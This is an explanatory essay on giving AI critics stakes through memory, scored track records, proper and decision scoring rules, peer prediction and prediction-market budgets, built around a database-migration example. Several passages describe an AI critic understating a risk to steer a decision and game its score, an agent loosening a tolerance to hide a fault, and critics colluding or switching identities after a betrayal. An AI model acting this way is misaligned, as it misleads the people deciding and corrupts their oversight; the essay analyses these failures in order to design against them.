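# Giving AI critics persistent stakes through memory, track records and scored reputations

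## Why an AI critic that starts afresh each time may have nothing at stake

An AI critic is an AI system whose role is to look for faults in a plan or piece of work produced by an AI in another role, and to report them to whoever decides what happens next. In many present systems, software starts the critic for one task, the critic returns its findings, and nothing carries over to the next task. Some researchers and companies have proposed or built critics that keep a memory between tasks, carry a record of how their past objections turned out, or earn resources when an objection proves right. Part of the aim is to give the critic a stake, meaning something that it can gain or lose through its conduct and that affects how it acts.

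Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes a design with a fixed role for critics. Drexler contrasts it with the single AI agent of older safety discussions, which holds its own goals, plans internally and then acts. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt, and generative models produce several competing plans, most of which are discarded. Critics compare and evaluate the rest, humans choose one, and separate agents carry it out in small steps within limits of time and budget. Each plan passes between roles as a written description, so other components (and, with caveats, people) can read it, and if a plan is badly explained, that is a good reason to reject it.

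Drexler warns against confusing these roles with the systems that fill them. One large model could fill every role. The critic may then be the same model as the proposer with a different prompt, so any motivation to press an objection has to come from the role's instructions, the information the critic receives, and the consequences of what it does.

### The episodic critic

Drexler's *Role Architectures* (2023) recommends running language models as "episodic agents", where an episode is one bounded run. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, stay fixed throughout. Each run begins with a fresh context, which is the text the model can read while it works. Each task in a series is therefore an independent trial, and its result has no effect on the next. *Role Architectures* recommends this because it keeps models focused and predictable. A team can try a critic on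 a hundred old plans and learn something about how it will do on the next similar one, and a run that goes wrong leaves nothing behind to mislead later runs.

Commercial tools have adopted the pattern for much the same reasons. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains how its coding tool can hand a job to a subagent, a separate instance of the model with its own context. Each subagent starts fresh, and the guide recommends this for code review because the reviewer does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the conversation that produced the code. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a separate grader that works in its own context window so that the first agent's reasoning cannot sway it. Starting the critic afresh is therefore often a deliberate choice, and any proposal to give it a history has to make up for the independence it would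 lose.

*Role Architectures* acknowledges that some tasks need storage that a model can read and write across runs, and that such storage breaks the independence between trials. This can be acceptable in a narrow setting, such as when an engineering AI adds reusable designs to a library one task at a time. To limit the risk, Drexler suggests that stored content should be interpretable and built from parts that describe definite things and processes, so that people can audit where it came from, what it contains and how later runs use it. He expects this to be difficult, since a readable memory may be less capable, and leaves open how large that trade-off is. A footnote describes a careless alternative, in which a model acquires a long-term memory that nobody designed because people post its outputs at web addresses it can later read.

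### Means without motives

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database. An AI proposer writes the migration plan. An AI critic reads it, sees that the conversion script mishandles one rare type of record, and puts the chance of data loss at 30%. Staff open those records only for the quarterly accounts, so it takes 90 days to find out whether any data was lost.

The objection is worth raising. If a delay to repair the script costs D, a loss would cost L, and the repair removes the risk, then the repair is worthwhile when 0.3 × L is greater than D, meaning that a loss would cost more than about 3.3 times as much as the delay. With customer records it probably would. But the objection is unwelcome because the team wants to finish this week, and the critic looks like a nuisance because the migration would have gone through without harm in seven cases out of ten. By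 the time anyone can tell, the run that raised the objection has been over for almost all of the 90 days.

In *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison asked what would stop one branch of government from absorbing the others. He thought external provisions had proved inadequate, and that the main security lay in giving the people who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist. The means are powers such as a veto. The motives come from tying officials' personal interests to the rights of their office, so that officials who let the office lose power lose something themselves, and will defend the office even if they lack public spirit. Madison saw the same policy of using rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives" throughout human affairs, both private and public.

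According to the essay, members of one branch should also have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and should not control their salaries. Judges are a partial exception. Other branches may appoint them because the job needs special qualifications, but permanent tenure soon removes any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

An open agency gives the critic the plan, an instruction to find faults, and a channel to the people who choose. It is less clear what motive the critic has to do the job well. If the records turn out to be missing on day 90, the run that warned of it gains nothing, and a run that kept quiet or raised ten baseless alarms would have lost nothing.

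In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that AI systems in general have no career or professional standing to protect, so the people and institutions around them bear the consequences of their bad decisions. In the paper's main example, an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation could get it to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, which would hide evidence of a real fault. A human scientist knows they may later suffer for such a shortcut. The agent may predict the same harm and take the shortcut anyway if the deployment rewards finishing, because, DeBardeleben argues, predicting a consequence is different from bearing it. The migration critic is in the same position, since it gave a forecast of 30% but has no stake in the outcome.

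A fair reply is that Madison was writing about people, whereas language models will look for faults because someone asks them to. Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) argues that training selects for performance on tasks and that the objective doesn't include a system's own persistence, so highly capable systems can respond to a role without having drives of their own. On this view, the assumption that a critic needs a motive is a habit of thought carried over from biology. Like Madison's tenured judges, the episodic critic has no reason to soften an objection out of fear, because nobody can threaten its future.

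However, *The Resource Frame* also gives a reason to doubt that instructions are enough. Developers select AI systems for perceived value, and the article predicts that this pressure will produce systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want. People appear not to want objections that hold up a release. A critic with no fear or ambition may therefore still soften its 30% figure into a remark about testing, because training favoured agreeable answers. That would be what Madison called a "defect of better motives", meaning a lack of them, and it is the best argument for giving the critic a stake. How strong this tendency is in any given model is an empirical question.

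### Memory, track records and payment

The least ambitious proposal is persistent memory, which is text or data that the critic can read and write across runs, stored outside the model's weights. Anthropic already offers this as a product feature. Its *Create custom subagents* documents an optional setting that gives a subagent a directory of files that persists between conversations, with the example of a code reviewer that notes recurring problems. At the start of each run, the system loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file, whichever limit comes first. That file is ordinary text, so a person can open and check it, roughly as *Role Architectures* called for. In May 2026 Anthropic added a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and tidies the stored memories. People can choose to review the changes before they take effect.

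This kind of memory can make the migration critic better at its job. For example, a note that the company's conversion scripts tend to corrupt rare records would improve its next review. But the memory gives the critic little added motive to be right, because nothing in the setup tracks whether its earlier objections were correct, and the critic is allowed to edit its own files.

A scored track record adds that mark. The operator stores the objection with its date and its 30%, waits for a later event or check to settle the matter, and records the result where the critic cannot change it. A proper scoring rule can then reward the critic for giving its honest estimate rather than a bolder or more timid one. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a related scheme for AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another. The scheme updates an agent's reputation when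 a downstream check, a challenge or a later contradiction gives evidence of the real outcome. A bluff might succeed once, but memory makes it a losing strategy over many rounds. The scheme also discards old evidence when a provider swaps the model behind an unchanged name. Critics need the same precaution, since one model's record may be a poor guide to how its replacement will perform.

The third proposal is to reward a critic when events prove its objection right. The operator can give it more computing time, more of the reviewing work, or more weight when it next objects, since an AI critic has no use for a salary. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* includes an optional version that works like a deposit, in which an agent stakes some reputation or budget on a claim and forfeits it if the claim proves confidently wrong. The migration critic might stake part of its reviewing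 budget on the warning about data loss, then get back more than it staked if the loss occurs and lose the stake if it doesn't. The critic would then gain from a correct warning and lose from a false alarm, unlike one that is only told to find faults.

Track records and payments work only if the critic keeps the same identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses markets in which an agent, or the person behind it, can drop one identity and start again under another. If switching is easy enough, the agent can use its good reputation to profit from a single betrayal and then return under a new identity, so reputation alone may fail to deter it. This worries me less for a critic inside one company, where the operator assigns identities, than for one hired on an open market.

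### Where a consequence can land

Under each of these schemes, something is supposed to happen to the critic on day 90, but "the critic" could mean several different things by then. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) helps distinguish them. It treats an AI's conduct as the product of patterns that gain or lose influence through several selection processes: reward during training, developers' decisions about what to deploy, and memory stores that many copies of a model share. Adding the context of the current run gives four places where a consequence can take effect.

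Within the current context, the critic can only face consequences that occur before the run ends, such as a rebuttal from the proposer or a follow-up question from a human. The missing records arrive long after that. The operator can, however, tell the critic that someone will score its objection in 90 days. This may change how the critic behaves, even though that run will never receive the score, because models learn from human writing how people behave when they expect to be held to account.

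A consequence recorded in external memory reaches a later run. On day 90 the operator adds a line to the file recording that the migration lost data and the warning was correct. The next critic to load the file benefits from that entry, but it is a different run from the one that took the unpopular position. If the software never loads the file, the entry has no effect on conduct. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for knowledge bases that many AI agents maintain together. Because some agents keep no state between runs, the protocol's sanctions cannot rely on deterrence alone, so they also contain misbehaving agents, for instance by limiting how fast they can act.

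A developer who has kept the original plan and the critic's answer can turn the day-90 result into a reward and use it to train the critic. Training changes the model's weights, so similar answers become more or less likely in every later run, without a memory file. If the same model is also the proposer, its proposals may change too. Such training need not make the critic care about the future. *The Resource Frame* points out that rewards in training are parameter updates, not something the system enjoys or accumulates; training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often. A critic could learn excellent judgement from thousands of resolved migrations and still attend only to the plan in front of it. Training may also be impractical for a company that rents its model from a developer, because the company may have no access to the weights.

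Finally, a track record can affect which critic the operator uses next. Once the results of enough migrations are known, the company can send its reviews to the critic with the better record and retire the other, and neither critic has to know. Some selection of this kind happens anyway. *Role Architectures* observes that systems whose results appeal to people encourage those people to keep and spread them, without intending or planning to. Without records, a team will judge critics on the day of the review, when the one that approved the migration looks better than the one that held it up. Records let the team judge them on day 90 instead, by how the migration has turned out. This is a good argument for keeping track records even if critics turn out to have no stakes, because the records improve the operator's choices.

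For DeBardeleben, retiring a critic would still be engineering control, and the appearance of continuity in such systems usually belongs to the surrounding infrastructure. This bears on the wider dispute over whether language-model agents can ground a reputation at all. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, answers the related claim that penalties cannot work on systems without fear or pain. Its argument requires only goal-oriented behaviour, not feelings. Even on that more generous view, the operator's choice whether to retire a critic can influence it in advance only if something in its context or memory indicates that future work depends on its current objection, or if training has already shaped it to act as though it does.

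## Scoring an objection as a forecast

A track record needs entries that someone can later mark right or wrong, but objections are rarely written that way. Suppose the migration critic writes that the conversion script "looks risky for some records". If records go missing, the objection can be marked right, but if none do, it can't clearly be marked wrong, because the script may still have been risky.

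*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a question format for language models that avoids this. Each question is whether a named event will occur by a set date, for example whether the official report for March 2026 will show US consumer prices up at least 4.0% on the year. The model receives only information from before a cutoff and answers with a probability. After the set date, a fixed outside resolver with no access to the forecast or its reasoning records yes or no. The researchers drop any question that can't be settled unambiguously.

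The migration objection fits the same format. The critic gives a 30% probability that at least one customer record will be missing or altered on day 90 if the team runs the plan as written. The accounts staff can check the outcome with a database comparison that they design before the migration and run without having seen the critic's figure.

Scoring an objection as a forecast leaves out what is probably its most useful part, the explanation of which records the script mishandles and why. A critic can also be right about the fault but wrong about the event, for example because no customer has a record of the rare type. The operator should therefore keep the explanation next to the forecast and treat the score as a measure of the forecast alone.

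### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and an outcome into a number. Let p be the critic's true belief that data will be lost, r the probability it reports, and y the outcome, which is 1 if data is lost and 0 if not. The rule is proper if reporting r = p gives the best expected score whatever p is, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The stricter condition matters because a rule can be proper and still give no reason to be accurate. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of paying an expert $5 regardless of the forecast.

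The Brier rule charges a loss of (r − y)². A critic with belief p expects to lose p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The critic controls only the first term, which is zero when it reports its belief. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. At p = 0.3, an honest report receives an average penalty of 0.21. The average penalty rises to 0.30 if the critic doubles its estimate to 0.6 or keeps quiet about the risk, which amounts to reporting zero.

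The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. With p = 0.3, the expected score is −0.61 for the honest report and −1.39 for a report of 0.01, whereas the expected Brier loss rises only from 0.21 to 0.29. An operator who mainly fears that critics will approve plans too readily might prefer the logarithmic rule. But a single report of zero, followed by a loss, scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Turtel and colleagues, who used both rules as training rewards, avoided this by clipping forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999.

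A flat bonus of one unit for every objection that proves right encourages the critic to object to everything, because even an objection with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01, while silence is worth nothing. A charge for false alarms reduces this incentive. If the charge is c, the critic gains by objecting only when p, the probability that the objection is right, is greater than c/(1 + c). For example, if a data loss would cost five times as much as the delay for a repair, the repair is worthwhile when the risk is above 20%, and a charge of 0.25 sets the critic's threshold at 20%. The deposit scheme in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* works similarly. From an objection under such a scheme, the team would learn that the critic puts the risk above 20%, but not whether it is 25% or 90%.

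### Scoring against a baseline

Raw Brier losses are a poor way to compare critics because a critic that reviews predictable plans will have low losses without any skill. The usual remedy is to subtract the critic's loss from that of a baseline forecast b, such as the failure rate of past migrations or the proposer's own estimate. The critic's gain is then (b − y)² − (r − y)², which averages (b − p)² − (r − p)² because the term for unpredictability cancels.

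With a baseline of 0.1 and a true belief of 0.3, the possible reports work out as follows.

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Gain if data is lost | Gain if no data is lost | Expected gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.19 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 (same as baseline) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.21 | +0.32 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | +0.65 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

A critic that repeats the baseline forecast earns nothing, and neither does a silent critic if the operator treats silence as agreement with the baseline. The critic can earn a reward only by adding new information. Subtracting the baseline's score doesn't change which report is best for the critic, because the baseline is fixed before the critic speaks. Chen and colleagues make the same point about prediction markets that pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast.

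Baseline scoring also rewards careful reading. Suppose a close read reveals a 30% risk in one migration plan out of three and no risk in the other two, so the average matches the baseline of 0.1. A critic that reads every plan and reports honestly gains 0.02 per plan on average, while one that never reads gains zero. Whether 0.02 is enough to motivate reading depends on how much effort reading takes and what a unit of score is worth. Chen and colleagues leave out the effort of forming beliefs, since they assume that experts already hold them and study only how to get experts to report them.

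### Adding up the scores

The simplest track record for a critic would be the sum of its scores over many tasks. If the tasks do not affect one another, each report affects only one term of the expected total, so the critic maximises the total by maximising each expected score separately. Under a strictly proper rule, that means reporting 0.3 on the migration, as it would if the migration were its only task. Weighting some tasks more heavily does not change this, so long as the critic's reports do not affect the weights. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) relies on the same property when it rewards a question-answering AI for several answers at once by summing a proper score for each.

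Keeping a record of scores therefore adds no new incentive by itself. A critic that maximises its score is already honest in a single episode, and a critic that is indifferent to its score will also be indifferent to the total.

The result fails when the tasks are linked. Chen and colleagues note that a trader who can forecast more than once in a market may gain by first misleading the others and then collecting the reward for a large correction. A baseline computed from the critic's own past forecasts would also create a link, because an honest report today could make tomorrow's baseline harder to beat. Giving critics more influence when they score well would create another, since a scoring rule is no longer strictly proper if the report affects the critic's reward through anything except accuracy. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows this for AI agents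 that gain autonomy by stating high confidence.

The ledger gives the operator evidence, but it accumulates slowly. The honest migration critic gains 0.04 per objection on average, but each objection scores either 0.32 or −0.08, and seven in ten get the negative score. The standard deviation is about 0.18, so the critic would need about 84 independent objections of this kind for its average gain to be two standard errors above zero. A company that ran one comparable migration a week and waited 90 days for each result would need nearly two years to collect that many scores.

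### When the team takes the advice

All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, but an objection is meant to change the plan. Suppose the team reads the critic's 30% forecast, which is above the team's 20% threshold, and repairs the script. On day 90 no records are missing. A simple ledger records a forecast of 0.3 and no loss, for a score of −0.08. The critic would have scored better by saying nothing, although it did what the company needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) remarks that people who ask an AI to identify future risks want its answers to become "self-negating prophecies", but this kind of ledger penalizes a critic for producing them.

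The critic can also anticipate this. If it reports 0.19, the team runs the plan as written and the critic expects to gain about 0.028. The critic therefore expects to score best by reporting a risk slightly too low to make the team change the plan, and the company takes a 30% risk that it would have paid to avoid.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe an extreme case in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few cases and a lower one leads to many, so no single number can be correct. The solution is to forecast each option separately, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions are correct whatever the policy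 makers do. Boeken and colleagues show more generally that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action it is conditional on.

The migration critic would give two forecasts, perhaps 30% if the plan runs as written and 1% if the team repairs the script first. The operator scores the forecast for the option the team chose and voids the other. If the baseline for a repaired script is also 1%, a warning that the team heeds now scores zero instead of −0.08.

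This removes the penalty but leaves the critic with an interest in the decision. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert says so, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar. The claim about wind is then never tested, and the expert's correct forecast for solar earns an expected 2/9 on the quadratic rule.

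The migration critic can exploit the scoring rule in the same way. It can honestly report 30% for the plan as written, then claim that the repair would raise the risk to 50%. The team leaves the script alone, so the critic gets its expected gain of 0.04 and its claim about the repair is never scored. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first identified this problem in 2010. Boeken and colleagues extend it into a general impossibility result. If nothing restricts how a forecast influences the decision, no nontrivial ordinary scoring rule reliably makes correct conditional forecasts the best choice.

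### Sometimes running the plan anyway

Decision scoring rules deal with this by using the decision as well as the forecast and the outcome. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the score by the probability of the option it chose. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and questions less likely to be marked count for proportionately more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

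Suppose the migration team commits to running the original plan anyway in 5% of the cases where a warning has persuaded it to make the repair, and to multiplying the critic's score by 20 when it does. The critic's expected gain from the original plan is 0.05 × 20 × 0.04, which is 0.04 again, so the critic can no longer gain by steering the decision. Falsely claiming that the repair is dangerous would now lower its expected score by 0.24, because the team sometimes tests that claim too. Chen and colleagues prove that, in markets with several forecasters, giving every option a positive probability is both necessary and sufficient to remove this incentive to steer. There are rare exceptions with a single expert.

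The drawback is that the team sometimes knowingly runs a plan it believes to be bad. Out of 1,000 heeded warnings like this one, it would run 50 plans unrepaired and lose data in about 15. The team can lower the probability of running these plans, but the multiplier then grows and the scores become noisier. At 5%, telling the honest critic from a silent one by the earlier standard takes about 1,750 objections instead of 84. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that human decision makers often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities they are using. The method is unacceptable for a plan that might injure people.

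Software teams often have an easier way to test an objection. They can repair the real script and run the original on a copy of the database, which settles the objection without harming any customer. They could do this every time, so they wouldn't need a lottery. This works to the extent that the copy behaves like the live system, and it can't test objections about how customers or competitors will react.

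Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding the forecast instead. Their "counterfactual Oracle" is an AI whose answers are occasionally withheld from every human reader. An automatic system scores only the withheld answers, so the AI scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. They tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, where published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the published ones, as intended. For a critic, this would mean occasionally sealing a warning and letting the plan go ahead, so the drawback is much the same as that of running a plan at random. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting a hidden question to a second Oracle, since people would then act on the second answer. A company with several critics would therefore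 have to withhold all their warnings on the same point. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the AI's planning model, so no real plan has to go ahead without its warning, but the result depends on that model.

### Removing the critic's interest in the decision

Hudson avoids randomising by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals. A critic then gains nothing by steering the team towards a more rewarding option, because its rivals receive the same reward. Suppose one critic lowers its forecast to 0.19 so that the plan goes ahead as written, while its rival honestly reports 0.3. The first critic expects to lose about 0.012 to the second. Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, all the critics report honestly on the best option and the decision maker can always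 choose it. In toy experiments, training on this objective also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

The central theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. But two critics built on the same model may share a blind spot, in which case both score zero and neither reveals the other's error. Honest critics also expect to score zero in equilibrium, so the scheme protects the decision but gives them little score to accumulate.

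Another option is to pay the critic according to how well the project turns out. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a principal who always follows the expert's recommendation, and shows that the workable payment schemes amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If a data loss costs five times as much as the delay D, running the plan as written has an expected cost of 1.5D, and repairing it costs about D. A critic with a 1% share therefore gains about 0.005D when the team heeds its warning. This is the only scheme here that directly rewards a critic for helping to prevent a disaster.

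In return, the company gives up the detailed forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and what it is worth on average, not about the probability of a particular outcome. Rewarding accuracy as well would give the expert a reason to recommend options that are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues find a partial exception. If the company knows that its options differ in value by at least some minimum, it can add an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh that difference. But the bonus applies only to the option the company takes, so the 30% forecast for the abandoned plan is never scored. The company must also give every outcome a numerical value, which Hudson regards as the main weakness of the approach. For schemes with several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that none should be able to sell shares short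 and profit when the project goes badly. A bonus for warnings that prove correct gives a critic much the same interest in failure.

If a company runs many similar plans after the same forecast, it can estimate how unpredictable each option is and subtract that from the score. An honest critic then has an expected loss of zero whichever option the company picks, so it gains nothing by steering the choice. Boeken and colleagues give a formula for this, based on the Brier rule, that needs at least two outcomes for each option the company takes. It could suit weekly software releases, but not a single migration.

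### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

A warning can change what happens even when the team keeps the plan. Suppose the staff take more care when the critic's forecast is higher, so that each additional ten percentage points in the forecast cut the real risk by two points. Suppose also that a forecast of 30% leads to a real risk of exactly 30%. Under the Brier rule, the critic then gets its best expected score by forecasting about 33%, which lowers the real risk to about 29%. The critic benefits from exaggerating because a lower risk is easier to predict, and that benefit outweighs the small loss of accuracy.

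Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's belief after it is published. They show that under broad conditions the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. In their example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, publishing a probability of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that probability correct, so honesty alone does not determine which one to publish. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

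For yes-or-no events, if a forecast's influence is bounded, some scoring rule can in principle bring the best report as close to honesty as desired. But such rules make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, and with three or more outcomes no rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where audits are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider procedures that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast, then update those probabilities and repeat. These lead towards honest fixed points because the forecaster never gets credit for moving the outcome. For the migration, the distortion is only a few points, in the cautious direction. It would matter more for a critic whose published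 warnings could move a market or cause a panic.

### Objections that never resolve

Some objections, such as the claim that a database design will be hard to maintain, can't be clearly proved right or wrong by any later event. Peer prediction scores such a claim by how well it helps to predict what other critics say. Suppose a second critic flags 20% of all designs, but 60% of those the first critic has flagged. When both flag a design, the first critic's objection scores ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A remark that leaves the estimate at 20% scores zero.

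*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A separate model, which can be small, estimates the log probability of one model's answer with and without seeing another's, and the score is the difference. In the experiments, asking a model to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. The tests used subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine, where the researchers had correct answers and withheld them from the scoring. The results are therefore weaker evidence about matters of judgement, where there may be no agreed answer.

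The guarantee of honesty holds only if the participants share the same prior beliefs about how answers relate to one another, or if the pool of models is large and varied, with limits on how far their beliefs differ. Even then, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning that no critic gains by lying alone. The theorems do not cover collusion, which Qiu and colleagues leave as an open problem.

Peer prediction can fail even when critics do not collude. If they all object to any plan longer than 50 pages, their objections will predict one another very well even if nobody has read the plans. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) studies shared signals of this kind, which are easy to observe and reveal little about quality. It finds that, under natural conditions, adding peer prediction to occasional checks against the truth does not reduce the number of checks needed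 to secure honest work, and can increase it. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) replies that this result is unsurprising, because the theorem in effect assumes peer-prediction mechanisms that are worth no spot checks at all. It nevertheless accepts that easily observed signals are common in practice and make this a potentially strong criticism. Later mechanisms try to resist such signals, for example by assuming that participants who work harder can also see whatever the lazier ones see, which lets the scoring separate the two kinds of information.

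Peer prediction is especially unreliable when the critics are built on the same model, because they share training and are likely to notice the same superficial features. A company that used it for objections about maintainability would still need to have an engineer examine a random sample of the designs in depth, and to score the critics on the findings.

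## Paying critics through markets and budgets that carry over

A company that uses several critics has to combine their forecasts, ideally giving more weight to the critics that have forecast well. A prediction market can do both. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a named event happens, and the price serves as their joint forecast. Human markets of this kind have a good record. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites internal markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight.

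An ordinary market may fail on a question as narrow as the database migration. If one critic has found the fault in the conversion script and everyone else knows they are uninformed, nobody has a reason to bet against the critic, so no trade takes place and the price never reflects what the critic found. Hanson calls this the thin-market problem.

### A chain of scored forecasts

Hanson's remedy is the market scoring rule, under which the operator is always willing to trade. The operator posts a starting forecast, and any trader can replace the current forecast with its own. Once the outcome is known, the forecasts are scored with a proper scoring rule, and each trader receives the score of its own forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. With a single critic, this is the same as scoring against a baseline, and with several, each forecast becomes the baseline for the next.

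The logarithmic version is the usual choice. A trader who moves the price from m to r receives b × ln(r/m) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − m)) if it doesn't. The constant b, called the liquidity, sets the size of the payments. Suppose that b is 100 and that the price of "data loss" starts at 0.1, the failure rate of past migrations. A critic that estimates the risk at 0.3 moves the price there. It gains about 110 if data is lost and loses about 25 if not. By its own estimate, its expected gain is about 15. In effect, it has bought about 135 contracts that each pay 1 if data is lost, for a total of about 25, with the price rising as it bought.

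Now suppose a second critic runs the script on a copy of the database, sees records disappear, and raises the price to 0.9. If data is lost, this critic also gains about 110, so the operator owes the two critics about 220 in total, the same amount one critic would have earned by moving the price from 0.1 to 0.9 alone. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the operator's bill depends only on the first and last forecasts, because the scores of the forecasts in between cancel. If the starting price of 0.1 is a fair estimate, the operator's expected bill is at most about 33, however many critics trade.

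The operator still has to choose b, and *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes this choice as more art than science. If b is too small, a few contracts swing the price wildly. If it is too large, the price hardly moves even when critics trade heavily.

### A budget as a track record

Each payment described so far concerns a single plan. The market creates a track record for each critic when critics pay for trades from a budget that carries over from one plan to the next.

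*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses traders who bet against one another at the price that balances the stakes on each side. Each trader follows the Kelly rule, staking the share of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth after the bet. At a price of m, a trader who gives the event probability p stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on it if p is above m, or (m − p)/m against it if p is below m.

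Suppose two critics each have a budget of 100. One forecasts a 0.3 chance of data loss and the other forecasts 0.1. Their stakes balance at a price of 0.2.

| Critic's forecast | Stake | Budget if data is lost | Budget if no data is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.5 on a loss | 150 | 87.5 |
| 0.1 | 50 on no loss | 50 | 112.5 |

The market multiplies each critic's budget by the probability that the critic gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the market gave it. If data is lost, the first critic's budget is multiplied by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, where a critic's share of the wealth stands for the probability that its forecasts are the right ones. The price is always the average of the critics' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If data is lost and both critics repeat their forecasts for the next migration,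 the price will rise from 0.2 to 0.25.

The budget therefore condenses a critic's past results into one number, which sets how much its next forecast counts. If 0.3 is the correct figure for every plan, the better critic will typically hold more than 95% of the combined budget after 19 migrations, though there is about a 13% chance that bad luck will leave it with the smaller budget. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, even in the worst case, the price's total logarithmic loss over any number of plans exceeds that of the best critic by at most ln(1/w), where w is that critic's starting share of the wealth. For two critics with equal starting budgets, this limit is about 0.69.

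A market's price can improve without the critics learning anything. In one simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders equal wealth and fixed beliefs about an event's probability. After the event happened in 10 of 15 rounds, most of the wealth had moved to traders whose beliefs were close to two thirds. The price improved only because money changed hands. A critic that starts each episode with no memory of earlier ones, and doesn't know it has a budget, would work just as well if software placed its bets. In *Learning Parameters by Prediction Markets and Kelly Rule for Graphical Models*, Sun (2013) builds an automated trader that lets participants state their beliefs and leave the size of their bets to an algorithm.

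A persistent budget can thus improve the company's forecasts even when the critic has no stake in it.

Old results may also deserve less weight when a company replaces its models often. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that market prices give old results less weight if traders bet more cautiously. When each trader staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price roughly tracked an average of past outcomes in which each result lost 4% of its weight every round.

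### Bankruptcy and delay

The Kelly rule is cautious, and a critic that maximized its expected budget would not follow it. At a fixed price of 0.1 and with a belief of 0.3, such a critic would stake its whole budget. The budget would triple on average, but the critic would lose everything seven times in ten. Even with correct forecasts, it would survive five such bets only about once in 400 attempts.

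A critic can lose its influence before it runs out of budget. In the logarithmic market with b at 100, a critic with only 10 left can raise the price of data loss from 0.1 to about 0.19 before its possible loss equals its budget. The team repairs the script only if the risk is above 20%, so a few unlucky results could stop a correct warning from leading to a repair.

Letting critics bet money they don't have creates a worse problem, which Hanson calls "heads I win, tails I'm bankrupt". The critic keeps its winnings, and the operator covers the losses it can't pay. To prevent this, Hanson proposes holding the trader's largest possible loss as a deposit until the event resolves. The problem comes back if the operator gives every bankrupt critic a new budget or lets it rejoin under a new name.

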